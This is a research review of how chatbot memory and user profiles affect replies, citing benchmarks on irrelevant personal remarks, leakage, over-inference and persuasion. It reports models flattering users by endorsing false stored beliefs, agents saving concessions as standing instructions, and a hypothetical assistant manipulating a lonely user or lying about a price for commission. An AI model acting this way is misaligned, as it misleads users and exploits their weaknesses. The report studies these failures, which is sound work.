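The written profile led to better personalized replies than the whole history did, with about 1% of the text. The profile was nearly useless for finding a particular old post, because a summary leaves out such details. Retrieval can return outdated facts, since a note about planning a cruise still matches a question about holidays long after the cruise is over. In the test of changed preferences, GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated preference 51% of the time with retrieved facts and 26% with the profile.

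PersonaMem-v3 doesn't test models without information about the user, so it can't measure what memory adds to a generic answer. Its scoring also rewards replies that use relevant preferences, which isn't quite the same as helping the user. The users are only partly real. Their activity comes from pooled records of about ten people with similar interests, but GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, wrote their biographies, posts and conversations.

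There is much less evidence from real users. The closest is still Chan and colleagues' experiment, where people scored somewhat higher on comprehension with personal medical summaries than with standard ones. The personal summaries drew on questions the reader had just asked, so the experiment provides little evidence about notes from months ago. A direct test would give some users memory and others none, then measure how well each group completed its tasks. OpenAI's published comparisons include only sample answers and recall scores.

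### Remarks that nobody needed

A chatbot that has notes about a user tends to mention those notes. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models user profiles and unrelated questions. One profile, of a widowed, diabetic, retired police officer, was paired with a question about what GDP measures and how it differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly, then added, "Given your background as a retired police officer", and compared GDP to crime statistics.

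That remark is silly but harmless, while other replies went further. An intern who asked about the time value of money got advice on saving from a small income. When a user asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro began with condolences for a grandparent's death because the user's profile mentioned an inheritance. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended an explanation of balance sheets by mentioning the user's new baby, financial anxiety and lack of sleep, and suggesting college counselling. If a colleague saw that reply on the user's screen, the user would lose some privacy for no benefit.

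Wang and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 100, where 100 means no unnecessary personal references. With a profile in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3. A profile evidently doesn't have to cause unnecessary personal references, and how developers train a model to use one must matter a great deal.

How the system supplies information also matters. Every model scored above 84 when it had access only to past conversations and no profile. In that condition, a separate step first determined whether the question called for any memory. A question about GDP doesn't, so if the step gets this right, it retrieves nothing and the model has nothing from memory to bring up.

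Many memory systems rarely make that decision. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 questions around the long-running conversations of 20 speakers and tested three kinds of over-personalization:

- Irrelevance, where a reply brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for. Some questions are on unrelated subjects, and others are bait that only seems to concern the user's interests.
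- Repetition, where different questions get nearly the same personalized answer.
- Sycophancy, where the model defers to the user's claims, values or supposed memories.

The researchers tested six models with four memory systems and without memory. Every model scored highest without memory, and adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results for irrelevance, repetition and a separate recall test. Higher scores are better on every measure.

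| Memory system | Recall of past conversations | Unrelated questions | Bait questions | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| Simple retrieval | 48.7 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| Mem0 | 6.1 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| MEMOS | 77.9 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 |

Models without memory were bound to score almost perfectly, because a model can't mention a hobby it has no record of. The differences between memory systems are more informative. MEMOS was by far the best at recalling past conversations but among the worst at leaving them out of unrelated answers, so a developer who chose a system by its recall score would have picked one of the most intrusive. Weak recall doesn't prevent intrusion either, since Mem0 recalled very little here and still scored poorly.

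The variety score is 1 minus the average embedding similarity between a model's answers to different questions. A chatbot that turns every question into one about hiking gets a low score. But a chatbot that gives a vegetarian only vegetarian recipes would also lose points, so a low score doesn't always indicate a fault.

To explain the bad answers, Hu and colleagues examined how the systems retrieved and used notes about the user. Even when a question had nothing to do with the user, the memory systems retrieved many notes, most of them only weakly similar to the question. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention here is a number in the network that controls how much each piece of text influences the processing of the others. Hu and colleagues call this "memory hijacking". High attention doesn't prove that the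 notes caused the bad answers, but it is consistent with replies drifting from the question to the user.

Replacing a user's whole history with a written profile can make a model more or less discreet, depending on the model. In PersonaMem-v3, this change lowered GPT-5.5's average score for restraint from 75.4% to 71.0% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57.0% to 69.9%. In tests that involved a sensitive event such as a bereavement or divorce, Gemini revealed private information 37% of the time with the whole history and 6.5% with a profile. Jiang and colleagues also had each model use the profiles the other had written, and both showed more restraint with GPT-5.5's. So Gemini's improvement didn't come from writing more discreet profiles. It seems to treat a profile as background, whereas GPT-5.5 treats one as material to use.

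### Options that disappear

A profile can also change an answer that doesn't mention the user. Wang and colleagues asked the models 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 invented people, and pooled the answers into a list of options for each question. A language model then marked the options that would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4's answers covered 87% of the useful options without a profile and 34% with one.

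Personalization is meant to narrow the options somewhat. Someone with a bad knee doesn't want 20 exercises when five would suit them. But this measure counts only options that the judge considered useful for that person, and the models left out most of those. What they left out also depended on gender, age and health, which suggests that they were partly following stereotypes. Users can't object to these omissions as they could to the remark about the police officer, because they never see the missing suggestions.

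How much this harms anyone is unclear. Annotators' ratings of how useful the replies were didn't rise or fall in proportion to the changes that Wang and colleagues measured. Six people checked 102 of the automatic judgments and agreed with 84% to 90% of them, depending on the type of problem. But they were checking a score and its explanation, which is likely to produce more agreement than scoring the replies from scratch. The stored conversations were invented and contained nothing that would help answer the question, so the test could find the drawbacks of memory but few of its benefits.

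### Facts the user never gave

All these tests assume that the notes are true. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) studied over-inference, where a model states or stores things about a user that the evidence doesn't support. Their benchmark, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about an invented person. In their example, the user is a software engineer who went climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee. A model might conclude that the user lives in a modern minimalist apartment and is probably single.

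Each of 12 models carried out six tasks for 150 such people. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups. *Grounded* claims repeat what the user said, and *reasonable* ones add a single common-sense step. *Stereotype* claims rely on what people of that kind are supposed to be like, and *fabricated* claims have no basis. The rate of over-inference is

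(stereotype + fabricated) / all claims

It ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. A human annotator who sorted 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred. This is a much stronger check than the one in Wang and colleagues' study.

Models over-inferred in 27% of their claims when they chose a birthday gift and 59% when they described the user's apartment. The higher figure partly reflects the task, since nobody could describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without making most of it up. Still, a model could ask about the apartment or say that it is guessing. The benchmark also rightly counts lucky guesses as over-inference, because a chatbot can't know which of its guesses are correct.

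A made-up apartment does little damage in a single reply, but it matters more if the system saves it as a fact. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 models updated a user profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine kept adding inferred details at a steady rate, and the models that added them fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier inferences. Real products may do better, because the pilot used only two invented users and the researchers told the models to preserve what they had already written.

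One safeguard would be to have the model check its own claims. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inferred, while the judge classed 49% that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to over-infer the most, though with so few models this could be chance. Self-checks were better at comparing claims by the same model. They ranked an unsupported claim as more doubtful than a supported one 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

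Another safeguard is to wait for more evidence. When Jiang and colleagues built their users, they kept a lasting preference only if many separate actions supported it, with a like or a save counting twice as much as a long look at a post. This would screen out a preference based on one climbing trip. But repetition can't always show why someone does something. In Woodward's example, Gemini might conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a parent loves golf, when they are there because their son plays. More photos would only make the mistake look better supported. The assistant could settle it by asking, as it could with the user who keeps saying "fine".

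### Removing notes, or only sorting them

The simplest remedy for irrelevant remarks is to have the model first consider whether it needs the notes. Wang and colleagues tried this with five models. With both a profile and past conversations available, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding unnecessary references rose from 15.6 to 91.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 21.5 to 81.0. The extra step was much less effective at restoring the missing options. Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage of useful options rose from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% when it had no information about the user. The model can leave the police career out of its answer while that information still affects which suggestions it makes.

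Developers can also remove notes before they reach the model. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the notes, and found that improvements in restraint often came with worse personalization. Hannoon and colleagues measured this trade-off with PersistBench, a benchmark with separate questions for leakage, where a note from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another, and for failure to use a note that would have helped. They also tried keeping all the notes but sorting them under headings such as health, work and finance. The table gives average failure rates, so lower is better.

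| How the notes reach the model | Leakage | Useful note not used |
|---|---|---|
| All notes in one list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Only notes similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| All notes under fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| All notes under headings the classifier can add to | 47.4% | 20.7% |

Filtering by similarity more than halved the leakage, but the model then failed to use most of the helpful notes. Inserting the full list at random would have done slightly better. If a system inserted it for a random 43% of questions and inserted nothing for the rest, leakage would be 0.43 × 56.2%, or about 24%, the same as with the filter. Useful notes would go unused 0.43 × 23.3% + 0.57 × 100% of the time, or about 67%, compared with 71% with the filter. A less strict filter might do better, but this one didn't help tell useful notes from useless ones. A note can closely match a question without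 helping to answer it, as the question about vegetarianism in Britain suggests, and this is also why Hu and colleagues' bait questions worked.

Sorting the notes reduced leakage less but had no such drawback. When the language model that sorted them could add its own headings, such as "family", leakage fell in all seven models, and they used helpful notes slightly more often. A heading suggests where a note belongs but doesn't stop the model from using it elsewhere. Dividing the headings into subheadings worked less well, reducing leakage by an average of 4.2 points.

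These rates can be used for a rough version of the break-even calculation from the start of the report. A chatbot without memory leaks no details but misses every one that would have helped. If a leaked detail is as bad as a missed one, the plain list beats having no memory when more than 42% of questions call for a note, and the list with flexible headings does when more than 37% do. The break-even point is probably much lower in real use. PersistBench is designed to find failures, so ordinary questions should cause fewer leaks, and an awkward remark about someone's old job does less harm than a recipe that ignores their allergy. But a user who mostly asks about GDP and balance sheets may well be better off with a generic assistant.

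Sorting works best when each note clearly belongs under one heading, and many don't. An allergy, for example, is a health matter that also affects cooking and travel. Claude's separate project memories are a stricter kind of sorting, because notes from one project don't reach another. This prevents leaks, but users have to explain again in each project how they like reports written. PersistBench is also an easy test of organization, with at most around 16 notes per question, whereas someone who has used a chatbot for years may have hundreds. Sorting also barely helped with stored beliefs that make a model more likely to agree with the user. The failure rate on those questions was 96.5% with a plain list and about 95% with headings.

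## Stored user profiles and sycophancy

Sorting notes under headings barely helped with stored beliefs, probably because a belief can be filed under the right topic and still be wrong. Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March that antibiotics always clear up their colds within a few days. The chatbot replies that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics don't work on viruses, and that most colds get better without treatment. The memory system then saves the note "User recovers from colds quickly with antibiotics". In November the user asks, "What's the quickest way to get over a cold?"

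A generic assistant doesn't have the note. It recommends rest, fluids and something for the aches, and says that nothing cures a cold. If it doesn't mention antibiotics, the user keeps the belief and may ask a doctor for some.

An assistant with the note can improve on this advice by adding that antibiotics won't help, which this user needs to hear and most others don't. It can also do worse by suggesting that the user ask the doctor for antibiotics, saying they have worked well before. That would be sycophancy, even though the question was neutral and didn't mention antibiotics.

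### Why a profile makes agreement pay

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that earlier research often blames this training for sycophancy, because people prefer replies that agree with them. Suppose one user in ten believes that antibiotics cure colds, and users give these ratings out of 10:

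| Reply | Users with the belief | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics won't help | 4 | 8 |
| Ask about antibiotics | 7 | 2 |

If an assistant gives everyone the same reply, its average rating is 7.6 for the true reply and 2.5 for the false one, so training on ratings favours the truth. An assistant with profiles can tell which users hold the belief. If it gives them the false reply and everyone else the true one, its average rises to 7.9, but a tenth of its users get bad advice. The generic assistant is honest here only because it can't tell which users the false reply would please. If more than two-thirds of users held the belief, ratings would favour a generic assistant that gave everyone the false reply.

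An assistant can use a profile without becoming sycophantic if the profile affects how it presents an answer but not what it concludes. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist. If the cardiologist asks about a new treatment guideline, the assistant should use professional terms and skip the introduction. If the cardiologist prefers treatment A but the patient's results support treatment B, the assistant can still use professional terms but should recommend B.

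Some notes should change the content of an answer. A penicillin allergy affects which drug is safe, and a taste for spicy food affects which restaurant to suggest. Those notes record facts about the user. The note about antibiotics records an opinion about medicine, which the assistant shouldn't treat as evidence.

### How often stored beliefs change the answer

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 objective questions, each paired with 4 to 16 notes about the user. Some notes invited one of three kinds of sycophancy: agreeing with a stated belief, confirming how the user sees themselves, or deferring to the user's claimed expertise. In the antibiotics example, a note of the third kind might describe the user as a nurse who swears by antibiotics for colds. Average failure rates for the three kinds ranged from 92% to 95%.

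The benchmark also has 200 questions on leakage and 100 on using helpful notes. Each model answered the sycophancy and leakage questions three times, and Pulipaka and colleagues counted a question as failed if any answer was bad. The table also gives the sycophancy rate for a single answer.

| Model | Sycophancy, one answer | Sycophancy, any of three | Leakage, any of three | Helpful notes not fully used |
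|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 59.0% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.0% | 82.0% | 17.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% | 83.5% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.0% | 87.5% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.5% | 100% | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 99.0% | 100% | 86.0% | 5.0% |

Across all 18 models, the median failure rate was about 98% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage. Leakage was worst when notes about the user's education affected answers about health. Models that leaked more also tended to be more sycophantic, but neither problem was strongly related to how well a model used helpful notes. Claude Opus 4.5 used almost all the helpful notes and leaked fairly little, so a model doesn't have to ignore its notes to keep them out of unrelated answers.

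The rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search that kept rewriting notes and questions to make several models fail. But the notes clearly matter, because when five of the models answered the same questions without notes, the average sycophancy rate was about 30%. Replacing the notes with ones from other questions lowered the rates from 59–100% to 6–42%.

Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students, who averaged 90 messages each, and then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without any context, and the change in percentage points when the model had a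 student's past conversations or a profile written from them.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Models learning from a profile what will please the student explains only part of this. Adding random conversations unrelated to the student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which some models may have taken as an instruction to be nice.

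The results on politics fitted the idea better. Jain and colleagues had two models explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to past conversations made no significant difference overall. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing.

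### What a note leaves out

In the antibiotics example, the chatbot corrected the user in March, but the note omits the correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how much this kind of omission matters. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a questionable moral rule. They then asked a multiple-choice question to which the belief suggests a wrong answer. The model received the question alone, with the full earlier conversation, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems.

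The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had previously got right. The figures for the question alone aren't zero, presumably because a model's answers vary a little each time.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
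| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The full conversation did much less harm than the notes, even though it contains everything in them. Mem0 mostly records what the user says, so its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral rule (44%) or criticized it (42%). Zep keeps more of what the assistant says, and its rate fell from 25% to 16% when the assistant had been critical. If the user accepted the criticism before the conversation ended, even Mem0's rate dropped to 7%.

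Users are sometimes right when the model is wrong, and then the same influence helps. In simulated conversations where the user held the correct view, Mem0's notes fixed 87% of the model's wrong answers to moral questions and 38% of those on science and medicine. Applying these rates to GPT-5.2 gives a rough idea of how often users must be right for the notes to improve accuracy:

break-even share = L / (L + G)

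On moral questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 55.7% when the user was wrong, a loss of 39.1 points. Only 5.2% of its answers were wrong to begin with, so it gains only about 4.5 points when the user is right. Users would have to be right 90% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. On science and medicine, the loss is 2.2 points and the gain is about 4.6, so users would need to be right only a third of the time. These estimates assume that a note recording a correct opinion never makes a right answer wrong. A user's opinion is more useful as evidence when the model is often wrong and isn't easily swayed.

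The antibiotics question is closer to the second group, so GPT-5.2 would probably have got it right despite the note. Weaker models are easier to mislead. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-8B on 1,550 questions across five tasks. In the first three, the model must keep a note from deciding the answer. In the other two, it must choose the right note and use it. The table gives DeepSeek's accuracy with the full earlier conversation and with two memory systems.

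| Task | Example or aim | Full conversation | Mem0 | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a note | Liking a city doesn't make it the capital | 61.7% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| Limit a note | A taste for short texts doesn't override a team report's requirements | 79.0% | 28.0% | 83.0% |
| Put evidence first | A favourite laptop shouldn't outrank one with better specifications | 59.7% | 41.7% | 82.6% |
| Use the latest note | Follow a preference that has replaced an older one | 77.7% | 56.9% | 73.4% |
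| Use a valid note | Tailor a recommendation to the user's tastes | 60.3% | 55.3% | 58.3% |

Without memory, DeepSeek got 74.3% of the first group right, so memory lowered its accuracy by at least 10 points. In that group, the full conversation lowered accuracy about as much as the notes did, unlike in Bensal and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Xiang and colleagues included the beliefs as passing remarks, such as a user recalling that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space. If nobody corrected the remark, the full conversation contained no correction that the notes could leave out.

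Retrieving the right information didn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Qwen3-8B had to weigh a user's preference against evidence, A-Mem always retrieved both, but the model answered correctly only 26% of the time.

### Agents that write their own notes

In these experiments, the researchers or a separate memory system decided what to store. Some personal agents decide this themselves, so an agent that gives in to a user once can save the concession as an instruction for later. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this persistent sycophancy.

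In one case, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and that a cluttered room calls for "Sentimental Archiving", which means cataloguing and keeping everything. The agent saves this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method, but the agent still tells the client to catalogue every item.

Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks like this with 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Each task had a five-message chat in which the user made a claim, then a second chat with three neutral questions. The agent could carry information into the second chat only in notes it chose to write. In that chat, agents failed 68.1% of the time if they had saved the claim and 35.6% if they hadn't, averaged over four measures of failure, such as siding with the user and treating the claim as fact.

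The notes often made the claim sound more certain than the user had. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a standard procedure. The note about antibiotics, for example, records the user's explanation for getting better as part of their medical history. In 25% of runs, the agent left out that the claim came from the user. Even when the second chat was about a different subject, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

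Since the agents chose what to save, they may have saved the claims they were most likely to repeat anyway. But the gap was still 28 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task.

Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But the newest models from four developers still failed far more often with a saved claim (40.8%) than without one (16.8%).

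Retracting the claim in conversation didn't help much once the agent had saved it. In Hermes-Agent running MiniMax-M3, a retraction lowered the failure rate on questions about the same subject from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered the rate to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified lowered the rate to 27.8%. Retraction worked far better in Bensal and colleagues' experiment, where the user changed their mind before the memory system wrote its notes. If the user in March had accepted the correction a day later, in a different chat, the old note might well have remained.

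A firm instruction not to save such claims, given before the first chat, lowered the overall rate from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing. The agent still saved 14% of the claims, down from 23%. That drop is too small to explain the whole improvement, but the remaining notes were also less likely to overstate what the user had said.

### Is the problem the memory or how models use it?

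Bensal and colleagues conclude that memory increases sycophancy because of how current systems write notes, and that it doesn't have to. They tried three changes to Mem0 and ran each on a separate test of recalling facts from long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
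| Notes that include the assistant's side | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the conversation in place of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Better notes cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, to 12.8%, without hurting recall. This is good evidence for their view, although the rate is still about twice that with the full conversation and far above the 1% with no memory. In the improved versions, including the assistant's side of the conversation often produced notes that attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user, and the summaries had no way to update old information.

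Better notes can't solve the whole problem, because true ones can mislead too. Ning and colleagues tested questions that came only with accurate, relevant notes, and accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Whenever a correct answer became wrong, the model had followed the note. For example, an assistant may correctly record that a user is a cardiologist but wrongly let that decide which treatment suits a patient.

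MemAdapter is a method for reducing the sycophancy that stored notes about a user can cause. It first generates different questions in which each note might come up, to find where the note would mislead. It then decides what each note may influence in the current answer, writes the answer, and checks that evidence supports it. On PersistBench, MemAdapter lowered the share of questions to which DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave at least one sycophantic answer from between 76.5% and 82% to between 51% and 58.5%, depending on the memory system. Four other methods reduced it less.

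Caution can also make an assistant worse at personalizing. With A-Mem, MemAdapter raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score on Xiang and colleagues' benchmark from 85.8% to 89.0%, but the model's accuracy at using valid notes fell from 79.7% to 70.7%. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate, its accuracy at using valid notes fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy across the tasks by 10 to 28 points. A strict similarity filter on PersistBench reduced sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to make full use of the helpful notes 97% of the time, which would leave a user with a practically generic assistant.

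*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) compared selective memory with no memory, using four small open models. To select memories, a gate labels each note as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and classifies the question as objective or personal. It then keeps the note, drops it, or adds a reminder of what kind of note it is. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gate averaged 44.0% accuracy on a sample of Xiang and colleagues' questions, compared with 13.5% without memory. But at least two of the five tasks can't be done properly without memory, so the generic design, which has none, was bound to do badly. The generic design was also the least sycophantic, though, and the gated model was still sycophantic on 35.8% of the questions that tested this.

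So the fault seems to lie largely in how systems write and use notes. GPT 5.1 gave no more sycophantic advice with a profile than without one, which suggests that developers can train a model to handle profiles well. Most of the models tested couldn't yet do this reliably, so a developer using one of them can't assume that a profile will be harmless.

The two designs can also work together. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its reply with one written without the user's context. For the cold, the assistant would first draft the generic advice to rest and drink plenty. It could then use the note to add that antibiotics won't help, but if the second version recommended antibiotics, the system would flag the change. Some changes would be correct, though. If the user had asked about a bacterial infection and the note recorded a penicillin allergy, the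 recommendation should change. The system would therefore still need something like Sharma and colleagues' labels to tell a fact about the user from an opinion about medicine.

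## Personal information, persuasion and manipulation

A sycophantic assistant uses what it knows about a user to agree with them, but the same knowledge might help it change their mind. That would be good if the user thinks antibiotics cure colds, but bad if the assistant earns a commission on what the user buys. Researchers can test whether such knowledge helps by giving a persuader personal information about some people but not others.

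### Reasons, weaknesses and lies

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to renew a gym membership, and the gym pays the assistant's developer for each renewal. The assistant knows that swimming helps the user's back and that the user has felt lonely since a divorce. It could point out that the gym has a pool. It could wait until late evening, when the user tends to feel low, and remark that people who leave a gym often lose touch with friends. Or it could falsely claim that the price goes up tomorrow.

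Jones and Bergen (2024) name each of these in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. *Persuasion* is their general term for influencing someone through their own thinking, in a way they could in principle resist. Mentioning the pool is *rational persuasion*, which openly offers reasons and evidence. The late-night remark is *manipulation*, which covertly exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. The false price rise is *deception*, a form of manipulation that works by creating a false belief. Mentioning the pool and making the late-night remark both rely on a user model, but the lie would work on almost anyone. So tailoring a message is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it manipulative.

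An assistant that mentions the pool but not the cheaper one next door has said nothing false, but it has used facts selectively, which Jones and Bergen give as a case where the two kinds of persuasion blur. One rough check is whether a remark would still work if the assistant explained why it chose it. The assistant could say "I mentioned the pool because swimming helps your back" without weakening the suggestion, but saying "I mentioned your friends because you get lonely at this time of night" would probably ruin the effect.

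We usually assume that manipulation is intentional, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have intentions. Jones and Bergen describe an approach that avoids this question by looking at how a model behaves and what its training rewarded. On that approach, a model can manipulate people even if nobody planned it.

A change of opinion doesn't show which kind of persuasion produced it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 people, therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it influences people. Most of the experiments below measured only the influence.

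### What the 81% figure compares

The best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive comes from online debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

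The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal information about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
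| GPT-4 with it | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% increase would turn a 30% chance into 44%. The figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without any, which means that it mixes the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. (An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had 820 participants and gave 81.7% for the same comparison.)

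Comparing the two GPT-4 rows isolates the effect of the personal information. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives odds about 49% higher with the information. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) gives an increase of 48.7% (P = 0.07, confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). They now write that this comparison can't establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

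Salvi and colleagues also convert the 81% into a head-to-head comparison. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human without it 64.4% of the time. The same conversion gives about 60% for GPT-4 with the information against GPT-4 without it, but the interval runs from 49% to 69%, so the information could have helped a lot or not at all.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalization a decisive factor. The paper appeared a month after the correction but still cites the larger figure, 81.2%, as confirming the size of personalization's effect.

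Two other results make the debates harder to apply to an assistant. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, people tended to finish more attached to the side they had argued, so part of GPT-4's advantage may be that it hardened opinions less. On the topics where people held the strongest views, GPT-4's advantage over humans was not significant, even when it had personal information.

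### Tailored messages against good generic ones

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested tailoring more directly. They had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues, such as sanctions on China and support for NATO. Some readers got a message tailored to their own political and demographic details, some got one tailored to incorrect details, and some got the best message GPT-4 could write for anyone. On average, compared with no message, support rose by

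- 4.83 percentage points with correct tailoring
- 6.20 points with the generic message
- 3.12 points with false tailoring.

The generic message was the most persuasive. Its lead over false tailoring was significant, but its lead over correct tailoring could be due to chance. On China sanctions, the generic message clearly beat the correctly tailored one, by 11.94 points to 7.29. Messages based on nine facts about the reader were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

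Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. It may also be right about a group's average opinion but wrong about the individual reader. Democrats, for example, differ from one another, so a message written for a typical Democrat can come across as a stereotype.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that used conversations instead of single messages. In it, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The study tested three ways of using personal information. The simplest added the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it to the model's prompt. The other two used this information and nine facts, such as age and party, to train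 the model or to choose between its possible replies. The table compares the average gain from personalization with gains from other changes.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply that a trained model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
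| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Personalization made conversations more persuasive, by a small amount (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64 points). The average conversation shifted people's views by 9.4 points, and personalization added about a twentieth of that. No single method of personalization added more than 1 point.

A generic persuader can still do harm. The prompt to use facts and evidence also lowered accuracy. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Someone who changes their mind because of a false statistic has been misled, whether or not the model had any information about them. The false claims don't seem to have increased persuasion, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

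### When the profile is wrong

People can report a changed opinion in a survey without giving anything up, so it is useful to test persuasion with real money, even a very small amount. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short appeals for cancer charities and let them split a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the appeals and people wrote the rest. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

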